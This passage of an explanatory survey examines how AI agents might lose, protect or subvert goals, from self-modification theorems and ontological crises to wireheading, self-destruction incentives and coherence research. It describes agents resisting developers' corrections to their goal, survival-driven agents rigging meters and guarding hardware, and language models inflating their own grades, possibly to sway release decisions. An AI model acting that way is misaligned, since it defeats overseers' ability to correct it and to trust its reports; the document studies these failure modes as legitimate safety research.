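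The theorem also relies on the strong assumptions that the agent always makes the best choice and knows what each modification would do. It doesn't cover changes that others make to the agent. And it doesn't count ordinary learning as self-modification, because an agent that learns by a fixed rule is still following its original policy.

### The costs of a stable goal

A realistic agent protects its goal even if the goal is a mistake. If the developers wrote "litres" when they meant "affordable water", the agent will resist their attempts to correct the goal. It will keep achieving its own goal and failing at its assigned one, as the takeover model predicts.

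Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may also undo useful parts of its design. Developers might want the utility function to improve as the agent learns what people value. But the agent judges later versions by the first one, so it has reason to stop the learning and keep the first version.

An AI may also stop itself from exploring, which could make it fail at its own goal. One example is the water agent that expects less reward from drilling into the aquifer than from using its old well. If its designers add Thompson sampling to make it drill anyway, it will expect the routine to reduce its reward, and it will delete the routine if it can. It will then never find out whether the aquifer is safe.

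### What if the agent makes small mistakes?

No real agent always makes the best choice, and even an almost perfect agent isn't guaranteed to keep its goal almost perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed this using the same model as Everitt and colleagues, but letting the agent fall short of the best choice by a small amount, ε.

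This ε is the most the agent's choice can lose in total over the whole discounted future, not the most it can lose each day. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, so an ε of 0.01 means that the agent starts out losing at most one ten-thousandth of that total.

Suppose that by step t the agent has turned into a version that will lose an amount δ from then on, compared with the original version in the same situation. At the first step, that future loss is worth only γ^(t−1) × δ, and this can't exceed ε. The largest possible loss, averaged over what the agent might observe, is therefore:

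δ = ε ÷ γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 229 steps:

| Step | Largest possible loss from then on, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 230 | 0.1 |
| 459 | 1 |
| 688 | 10 |
| 917 | about 100 |

The limit is so loose because discounting makes the distant future almost worthless to the agent. If each step is a day, everything the water agent could deliver after day 917 is worth slightly less than 0.01 on the first day. An agent allowed to lose 0.01 could therefore approve a successor that works perfectly for 917 days and then never pumps again. If the same agent couldn't modify itself and stayed within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation, it would never lose more than 0.01.

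Heavier discounting makes this happen sooner. With a factor of 0.9, the maximum possible total is 10, and the possible loss reaches it after about 66 steps. With a factor of 0.999, the possible loss takes about 11,500 steps to reach the maximum.

The formula limits only the average loss, so in an unlucky case the loss can come much earlier. Suppose the first reading has a one-in-10,000 chance of showing contamination. The agent could install a successor that never delivers another litre after that reading but handles every other reading perfectly. The loss would be 99 in the rare case, but only 0.0099 on average.

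Whether the agent has failed at its own goal depends on why it discounts. If it truly cares about the future that little, it has lost at most 0.01 by its own standard. If its designers added the discount factor only to make planning easier, the agent may have lost nearly everything they wanted.

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that always make the best choice according to slightly wrong information. Their losses don't grow with time, because such an agent never approves a successor that looks worse to it. For a discount factor of 0.99, the limits are:

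| What is slightly wrong | Largest possible loss, out of 100 | Does the limit grow? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices, by 0.01 in total value | 0.01 at first, about 100 after 917 steps | Yes |
| Its utility function, by 0.01 at each step | 2 | No |
| Its beliefs, by one percentage point at each step | About 99.5 | No |

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function fails at its assigned goal. If it overrates a bad option by 0.01 and underrates a good one by 0.01, it can lose 0.02 at every step, for a total loss of 2.

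Wrong beliefs make the agent fail at its own goal, and they can do far more damage. Suppose the water agent wrongly believes that a perfect pipeline has a 1% chance each day of failing forever. It then values the pipeline at about 50 instead of 100. If it also believes a nearly useless pipeline has a 1% chance each day of starting to work perfectly forever, it values that one at about 50 too, and might choose it. Tětek and colleagues proved that the limit of 99.5 is at most twice the true worst case, so the worst-case loss is at least about 50. So although the loss doesn't grow, an agent with wrong beliefs may lose most of the value from the beginning.

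Too much impatience can do as much harm. Suppose designers want a discount factor of 0.999 but the agent uses 0.99. It would rather supply the city fully for 69 days and never again than supply nothing for 69 days and supply it fully from then on. By the designers' standard, the first plan is worth about 67 out of a possible 1,000 and the second about 933.

These are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their model also leaves out people who might notice the decline and repair the agent. Random errors would often do less harm than errors that fall exactly where discounting hides them. But an agent that discounts heavily has little reason to check what its successors will do in three years, so the errors it misses may be the ones about the distant future.

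### When the goal no longer refers to anything

An agent can also lose its goal by learning more about the world. Its utility function assigns numbers to the states in its model of the world, or ontology. If it replaces that model with a better one, the old utility function may not apply to the new states. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

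His example is an agent that uses only classical physics to model the world and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms at all, which would leave it with no way to score a state. The water agent could have a similar problem if its first model divides water into "clean" and "dirty". A better model might list the concentrations of thousands of chemicals and microbes and have no category called "clean".

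The usual argument for stable goals relies on the agent judging any new goal by its present one. The agent can't do that here, because its present goal assigns no score to anything in the new model.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into the old states it most resembles. If U is the old utility function and φ is the translation, a new state s gets the utility U(φ(s)). When a new state resembles several old ones, φ gives each of them a probability.

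To find φ, de Blanc uses the actions and sensor readings that both models share. A good translation should let the agent predict an action's result in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. A program searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

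He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation from ten runs. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the old cell 3:

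| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over because the agent can still see the right-hand end. The second becomes ambiguous because old cell 3 was both third from the left and second from the right, and no cell in the longer corridor is both. Under the translation, the agent goes to the second cell from the right, but its designers might have meant the third from the left.

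De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models.

An agent can avoid the problem if its goal concerns only its sensor readings, which keep their meaning when its model of the world changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the signal is a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

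Hibbard proposes giving the agent a description of what its goal is about, such as text or pictures, to match against whatever model it learns. He says that if nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. An agent that finds no match and so scores every action the same would have no basis for choosing among them, as in infinitarian paralysis. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page mentions a harmless outcome, where the AI can no longer make sense of the world, and a catastrophic one, where it keeps applying its old preferences after they have stopped making sense.

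A goal like delivering clean water seems unlikely to lose its meaning completely. A better model has to account for the meter readings that the old one predicted correctly, so it will probably contain something that behaves like litres. Physicists still talk about temperature, for example, although they no longer think of atoms as tiny billiard balls. The goal seems more likely to become ambiguous. "Clean" might turn out to mean "within the legal limit for every listed chemical" or "safe to drink for a lifetime", and the agent's old goal may not determine which. Whichever meaning the agent adopts, it will have reason to protect that version, even if its developers preferred the other.

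### Could it reason its way out of its goal?

A very intelligent agent might also think about its goal and decide that it isn't worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for catastrophic risk overlooks this possibility. The case combines the claim that a superintelligence would be beyond human control with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses.

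The first claim requires more of the general intelligence that people have. People can reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop. The second claim requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal, but they doubt that an agent with only that ability could escape human control.

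Müller and Cannon imagine a far more powerful version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, the program can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Yet it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. To think about banks and electricity, it must already have considered the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a program that can do this should never question its goal.

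Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses the related view that a superintelligence must have morally adequate goals. If that view is right, a water agent that became intelligent enough would stop draining the farms, even if it then delivered fewer litres. It would fail at its original goal because it had adopted a morally better one.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He considers an AI that is meant to make people happy and plans to put them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical. Its programmers object that the plan must be a mistake. Loosemore argues that an intelligent AI would know it can make mistakes, since its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and it has to cut its searches short. It would therefore contradict itself if it treated its conclusion as beyond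 question. He thinks the AI would most likely notice the contradiction and modify itself to become safe.

But an agent that knows it makes mistakes has reason to doubt its beliefs, not its goal. If the council tells the water agent that draining the farms is a mistake, the agent should check whether the council knows something relevant, such as a plan by the farmers to block the pipes. If draining the farms does deliver the most litres, it isn't a mistake as judged by the agent's goal. The objection would be stronger if the agent's goal were to do what the council meant.

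Loosemore also objects that these scenarios assume an AI that reasons by formal logic from explicit goals. He contrasts this kind of AI with systems, including human brains, in which many weak influences combine to produce a decision. Language models are neural networks, so they are more like the second type. Such a system may have no single goal statement that overrides everything else. That could make it less likely to follow one bad instruction to the end, but could also make its goals less stable.

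### Häggström's reply

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about ethics but doubts that this would normally change its goal. He distinguishes between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. People can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes them less likely to conclude that it is. Similarly, an AI that cares only about winning at Go can consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games won, the claim is false, and a very intelligent AI won't believe it.

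The AI could also understand the claim in a human sense, for example to mean that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. It might agree, but it would have no reason to act on the claim, because its goal is to win at Go.

Häggström argues that Müller and Cannon are right only if three contested philosophical claims are all true: there is an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but thinks it deserves a probability above zero. Even if it were true, people might not be safe, since the correct morality could favour replacing humans with something happier.

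Häggström admits that part of his argument is circular. When a colleague asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, he answered that an AI that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better. This answer assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

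His reply is still convincing for an agent with an explicit utility function, because nothing in its design makes it act on any other standard. The human evidence that Müller and Cannon rely on is less relevant to such an agent. A person who gives up counting sand probably also cares about friends, comfort and being useful, and judges the counting by those concerns. Häggström suggests that people change goals easily because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI with a similarly untidy mix of aims might change its mind as people do, without any objective morality to guide it.

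Other possibilities lie between a goal that never changes and one correct goal that every intelligent agent reaches. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that an AI's goal could move over time towards one of several stable goals. Developers might then be unable to give an AI whatever lasting goal they wanted, but could choose a starting point that leads to a good stable goal.

### When a threat makes changing goals rational

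Häggström describes one situation in which his paperclip maximiser would deliberately give up its goal. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures it and reads its source code. If the maximiser refuses to adopt its captor's goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser can't pretend to agree, because the captor can see its goal in the code. It works out that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites itself.

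This fits the general argument for stable goals, since the maximiser judges the change by its current goal. It is also consistent with the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to how it has modified itself. A captor that reads the agent's code and rewards it for a new goal breaks that assumption.

The outcome also depends on how the maximiser makes decisions. According to Häggström, it gives in if it judges actions by their effects (causal decision theory) or by what they would be evidence for (evidential decision theory). The threat seems to fail if the maximiser follows functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed partly to protect agents from blackmail. Roughly, an agent using this approach chooses as if it were deciding what its decision rule will do everywhere, including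 in other agents' predictions. If others can predict that it will never give in, they have less reason to threaten it.

By its original standard, the maximiser has done as well as it could, because the alternative was to lose every paperclip within the captor's reach. But from then on it works to benefit ecosystems, and it would turn down a later chance to make more paperclips if making them harmed ecosystems.

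### What if it concludes that nothing matters?

Accepting moral nihilism, the view that nothing is really good or bad, wouldn't stop the water agent. Like the "philosophical landmine" about arbitrary goals, nihilism might seem to leave an agent with no reason to go on, but the water agent's program ranks actions by litres whether or not litres matter.

People can also keep their commitments without believing in objective morality. Häggström is sceptical of it but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

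Nihilism is a bigger problem for an agent whose goal is to do whatever is objectively good. Such an agent would face an ontological crisis, because its goal would refer to something missing from its new model of the world. If it were certain of nihilism, it would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so its fallback rule would determine what it did.

Even this agent could keep working if it weren't certain that nothing matters. If it scores every action 0 in the case where nothing matters, it can ignore that case when choosing what to do, just as it could ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation where its actions make no difference. A 1% chance that supplying a city with water is good would then be enough for it to turn on the pumps.

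## Could it falsify its own success signal or seek its own end?

An agent can keep the same goal forever and still do nothing useful if it finds an easier way to look successful. For example, if the water agent wireheads by fixing its flow meter at the highest reading, it no longer has to pump. An agent may also destroy itself, either because it doesn't understand that it depends on its hardware or because its rewards make self-destruction the best way to achieve its goal.

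### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied wireheading with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The program turns the world's output into what the agent observes. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged.

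Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI. All four have unlimited computing power, but they value different things. They keep their utility functions, unlike the hedonistic agent, which accepts a new one. Ring and Orseau argue for most of their results rather than fully proving them.

The reinforcement-learning agent values a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever, and it may do so before it is certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it could earn honestly if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because no reward can exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when:

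P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If the water agent could earn 0.8 a day by pumping, it would switch to the box by the time P passed 0.83. Ring and Orseau assume that exploring can make the agent confident enough to switch, so it would keep pumping only if pumping earned the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent tries to observe a particular result as soon as possible, and each step of delay halves the result's value. Suppose the result is a series of readings that show a full reservoir. Filling the reservoir takes ten steps, but the box, if it exists, can produce the readings in three. Filling the reservoir is worth 1/2^10, or 1/1,024, and trying the box is worth P/8, where P is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. The agent uses the box if P is greater than 1/128.

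The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It sometimes mispredicts real reservoir levels, so it programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns nothing about the world beyond the box from readings it used the box to write, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

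The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward, and can still observe the world through its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

### An agent whose only task is to survive

In Ring and Orseau's second version, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's program, so an agent that has fixed its reward at 1 could lose that reward. To see what such an agent would do, they consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0.

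The reinforcement-learning agent then receives a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its original program is intact. Ring and Orseau compare it with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The two agents get the same utility in every situation, so they behave identically if they fully know their environment. Ring and Orseau expect that agents that have to learn about their environment will also end up behaving alike.

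A water agent of this type would rig the meter and then guard its computers. It would keep pumping only if that helped protect them, for example because the council would shut the agent down if the taps ran dry.

The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and use the box afterwards. The prediction-seeking agent needs to look at the world to notice danger, but looking exposes it to observations it can't predict. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, because it couldn't investigate anything if it became a simpleton, but it has to keep learning as well as survive.

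Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for a general AI. It is the only one of the four that has no incentive to use the box, but its resistance to wireheading comes from a goal that few people would want to give an AI. If it ran a city's water supply, it would open a valve to find out what happened, and once it knew, it would have no reason to keep the water running.

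### Programs that raised their own scores

A program can wirehead without planning to deceive anyone. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how this happened in Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules. Eurisko searched for new rules of thumb in areas such as computer chips and naval war games, and scored each rule's worth. One of the first rules it created, H59, quickly reached 999, almost the highest possible score. Lenat's team couldn't understand why the rule scored so high until they found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

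This was hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard the team might add. The team finally created a small core of protected code that the rest of the program couldn't change. Another rule called for deleting every rule that Eurisko had created. Eurisko happened to delete that rule itself early on, which solved the problem.

Eurisko's scoring system gave credit to any rule listed as a discoverer, and one rule, H59, happened to list itself. Eurisko's assigned goal was to find useful rules, and by that standard H59's score was false. But H59 had no goal of getting a high score, and nothing suggests that Eurisko had its own goal of cheating.

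More recent programs have wireheaded by planning ahead. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) tested simplified versions of AIXI on grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 squares. The agents could earn rewards by finding dispensers, or step on a blue tile that replaced every later reward with about 10^16, far more than the dispensers could provide. Other versions of the tile changed the function that calculated rewards or made every square look as if it contained gold. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead used the tile consistently.

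Language models can be trained to do something similar. Developers increasingly use models' evaluations of their own work in training, which may give the models some control over their reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples under one of three conditions:

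| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | The same external measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same self-grading prompt, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the grade set the reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, where Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, but accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, where the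 right answer is clearer, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic.

Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and training put little pressure on it to lose that ability.

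The experiment shows that training can teach a model to inflate its grades if the grades are its reward. The researchers gave the models control of the reward signal, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would break into a protected one. It also measures only success at assigned tasks, so it can't establish whether either model had high grades as its own goal. Africa and Ting add that larger models might behave differently. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even if they didn't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers released it.

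### Is wireheading a failure?

Wireheading makes an agent fail at its own goal only if that goal is about the world. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have goals about their observations, and they use the "delusion box", which lets them alter those observations, to achieve them. They therefore fail only at the goals they were assigned.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user the most pleasant delusions possible but cut them off from real life. An agent that values reward would enter the machine, while one that values the state of the world would refuse.

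An agent whose own goal is to deliver water therefore has no reason to wirehead deliberately, though it might do so by accident, for example by recalibrating the meter badly and then trusting its readings. So although deliberate wireheading is a serious problem for developers, it is weak evidence that a capable AI would fail at its own goal.

An agent that pursues only the signal can fail at its own goal by wireheading too early. Suppose the water agent earns 0.8 a day by pumping, which is worth 80 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. If it rigs the meter, it gets 1 a day until the council notices and switches the agent off, and 0 after that. If the council takes 30 days, the false readings are worth only about 26. They would have to last more than 160 days to be worth more than pumping. A competent agent would wait until it could keep them going that long, but an impatient or badly informed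 one might lose most of its reward.

### Basing the goal on a model of the world

Hibbard proposed a way to give an agent a goal about the world even though it receives only observations. The agent learns a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then calculates its utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs when he can't see or hear them. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness by that belief. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

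He shows how this works with two small examples. In the simpler one, a switch stays in one position for four steps and then moves to a random position, which may be the same one. The agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other:

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

If the agent uses a delusion box, it sees false observations instead of the switch and predicts correctly only half the time, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard points out that this reason for avoiding the box no longer applies if the environment is completely predictable and the agent has already learned how it works. But such an agent wouldn't gain anything from the box either.

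Majha and colleagues object that an agent rewarded for its beliefs might tamper with them. It could edit its memory of how much water the city has, or replace its learning routine with one that always concludes that all is well. They say it is unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule would have a reason to tamper with them.

The answer seems to depend on whether the agent judges the edit by its present beliefs, much as the realistic agent judges a patch by its present goal. If it does, it has no reason to tamper. If it judges the edit by the beliefs it will have afterward, the stored belief is just another signal it can falsify.

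This approach also requires the designer to specify the goal in terms of the agent's model. Everitt and Hutter note that this may be very hard if the model is inside a neural network that the designer can't interpret. They propose an agent that instead treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. Before acting, it predicts both what its reward sensor will show and what reward the true utility function would give. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree.

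For example, the water agent might be certain that rigging the meter will produce a reading of 1, but think there is only a 5% chance that a dry city deserves a reward of 1. These predictions disagree, so the rule forbids rigging the meter. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent following this rule maximises the expected utility of the world according to its current beliefs about what is valuable. But the proof covers only a single action, and they don't have a reliable method for giving the agent beliefs that make the two predictions agree whenever its sensor is accurate.

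Even an agent that values the world needs an accurate model of it. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. An agent that makes such a mistake has the right kind of goal, but it dies because of a false belief before it can achieve anything more.

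### Rewards below zero

An agent with an accurate model may also destroy itself because its rewards make that the best option. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) traces this possibility to a technical feature of AIXI. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations, so the probabilities it gives to all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the paper interprets the missing 0.03 as the probability that the agent will die, meaning that it will never observe or act again.

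The agent provably gives death the same value as being in a state with a reward of 0 forever. Whether it tries to avoid death therefore depends on its other rewards.

Suppose the water agent can earn 0.8 a day by running the pumps well or 0.6 a day by running them badly. It can also destroy its own computers. The table shows the total value of each plan with a discount factor of 0.99, first with rewards between 0 and 1, then after the developers subtract 1 from every reward:

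| Plan | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pumps well | 80 | −20 |
| Run the pumps badly | 60 | −40 |
| Destroy its computers | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choices, and running the pumps well is still worth 20 more than running them badly. But the value of death stays at 0 because the developers never set it explicitly, so death goes from the worst option to the best.

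Martin and colleagues proved this for an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as another action has a value above 0. If its rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Developers could create the second type by accident if they penalised the agent for every shortage instead of rewarding every delivery. They could fix this by adding an explicit death state with a reward of −1 a day. Destroying its computers would then be worth −100, and the agent would go back to running the pumps.

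An agent that destroys itself for this reason achieves its own goal, since 0 is the highest total it can get, but it fails at its assigned goal because the city gets no water. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest designing agents to seek death as a safety mechanism, so that an agent would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself until it became superintelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that it would be difficult to give it a reasonably safe way to end itself.

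### Learning about a danger that leaves no survivors

An agent that wants to stay alive may still misjudge the danger, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose the water agent thinks there is a 50% chance that an old pump is safe and a 50% chance that each use has a 1% risk of destroying the agent. Each time it survives, it uses Bayes' rule to update towards the pump being safe. After 100 uses, it thinks there is a 27% chance that the pump is dangerous, and after 500 uses, less than 1%.

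Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this for AIXI. As it keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it falls towards zero, even if the true risk stays the same. The reasoning is sound given what the agent knows. If the pump were dangerous, the agent would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 uses, so most agents that survive that long have safe pumps. But an agent that has survived a dangerous pump by luck will also become more confident about using it.

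This doesn't make AIXI believe that it is immortal. Unlike an agent that must try every action, AIXI can keep choosing one that always seems safe and continue to believe that another, which looks like jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

### The anvil problem

An agent that doesn't realise its thinking depends on its hardware might also destroy that hardware. *Anvil Problem* credits Yudkowsky with pointing out that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because such agents are defined as being outside their environment. Like the ignorant agent that might accept the patch, AIXI plans as if nothing, including a falling anvil, could change how it makes choices.

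This need not conflict with Martin and colleagues' account, in which AIXI can expect to die. An anvil that ends all observations has the same effect as a program that stops, and AIXI can model such programs. Partial damage is harder for it to model.

For example, suppose the water agent uses some of its water to cool its computers. With cooling, it earns 0.8 a day. Without cooling, it could earn 0.82 a day if it kept making perfect choices, but its processors would overheat and its choices would become so poor that it earned only 0.1. A dualistic agent, which leaves its own hardware out of its plans, might expect to earn 82 over 100 days without cooling and 80 with it, so it might turn the cooling off and earn only 10.

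Such an agent might learn to avoid the damage without understanding it. If its rewards fell every time the computer room got slightly warmer, it could learn to keep the room cool. But this works only if the agent experiences minor damage before it does something fatal.

Researchers have often assumed that AIXI would fail if it were part of its environment, but they have rarely tried to prove it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined a version called joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. They proved that it can fail to learn even an environment that repeats the agent's last action. However, the proof lets an adversary choose the actions. When joint AIXI chooses its own, it might never produce the sequence that causes the failure, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave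 well in practice. They also found that rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is a more promising design. It uses a theoretical device called a reflective oracle, which lets an agent reason about environments containing agents as powerful as itself. This removes the mismatch between how the agent chooses its actions and what it can predict. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving its own hardware or software.

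The anvil problem is a stronger objection to AIXI as a definition of ideal intelligence than to a machine people might build. Engineers can include the agent's computers in its initial model of the world, and the human writing used to train language models already contains many descriptions of what happens when computers overheat.

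## Are the errors of current models consistent or random?

An ideal reasoner with the wrong goal would fail at its assigned goal in the same way every time, because it would keep choosing whatever served its own goal best. Language models can fail less predictably because they usually pick each word partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Researchers can ask the same question many times and check whether the model repeats its mistakes.

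### The hot mess survey

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which says that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth, but their goals change and conflict, and they often sabotage themselves. He had noticed that when language models misbehaved, they rarely had some other clear goal. Usually they did something poorly thought out, which a small change to the prompt could alter. He also argued that pursuing a single goal is a very strict constraint, which should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. Omohundro had predicted the opposite, that smarter agents would find and remove their inconsistencies.

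Sohl-Dickstein tested his hypothesis with 14 volunteers he knew, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

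This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged by calling it a pilot experiment. The volunteers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. People may also rate clever creatures as incoherent because they don't understand the creatures' behavior. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people can explain less of what the crow does.

The question about coherence also combined several ideas, including how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on a later critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that an entity can have one of these qualities without the other. A thermostat fits a single goal better than Google does, but a company with many goals isn't necessarily working against itself, unlike someone who keeps making and breaking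 the same resolution.

An agent could even become less coherent and more effective at the same time. Sohl-Dickstein suggests multiplying an agent's capability by the share of it that the agent uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 20 and a share of 90% would score 18, while one with a capability of 100 and a share of 30% would score 30. Similarly, a reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post that presented the survey, objected that a powerful agent doesn't have to be more coherent than a weaker one to harm it.

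### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these personal judgments with measurements. The team included Sohl-Dickstein and did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose four water agents each try twice to keep a reservoir at a set level, which counts as 0. The error is the average squared distance from that level. Bias² is the squared distance between the agent's average result and the target, and variance is the average squared distance between its results and their own average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error:

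| Agent | Results | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | −3, 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 0.9, 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | About 0.01 |
| D | −0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Agent A always misses in the same way, and agent B misses by the same distance in opposite directions. Agent D has the same ratio of variance to error as B, although its error is 900 times smaller. For a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

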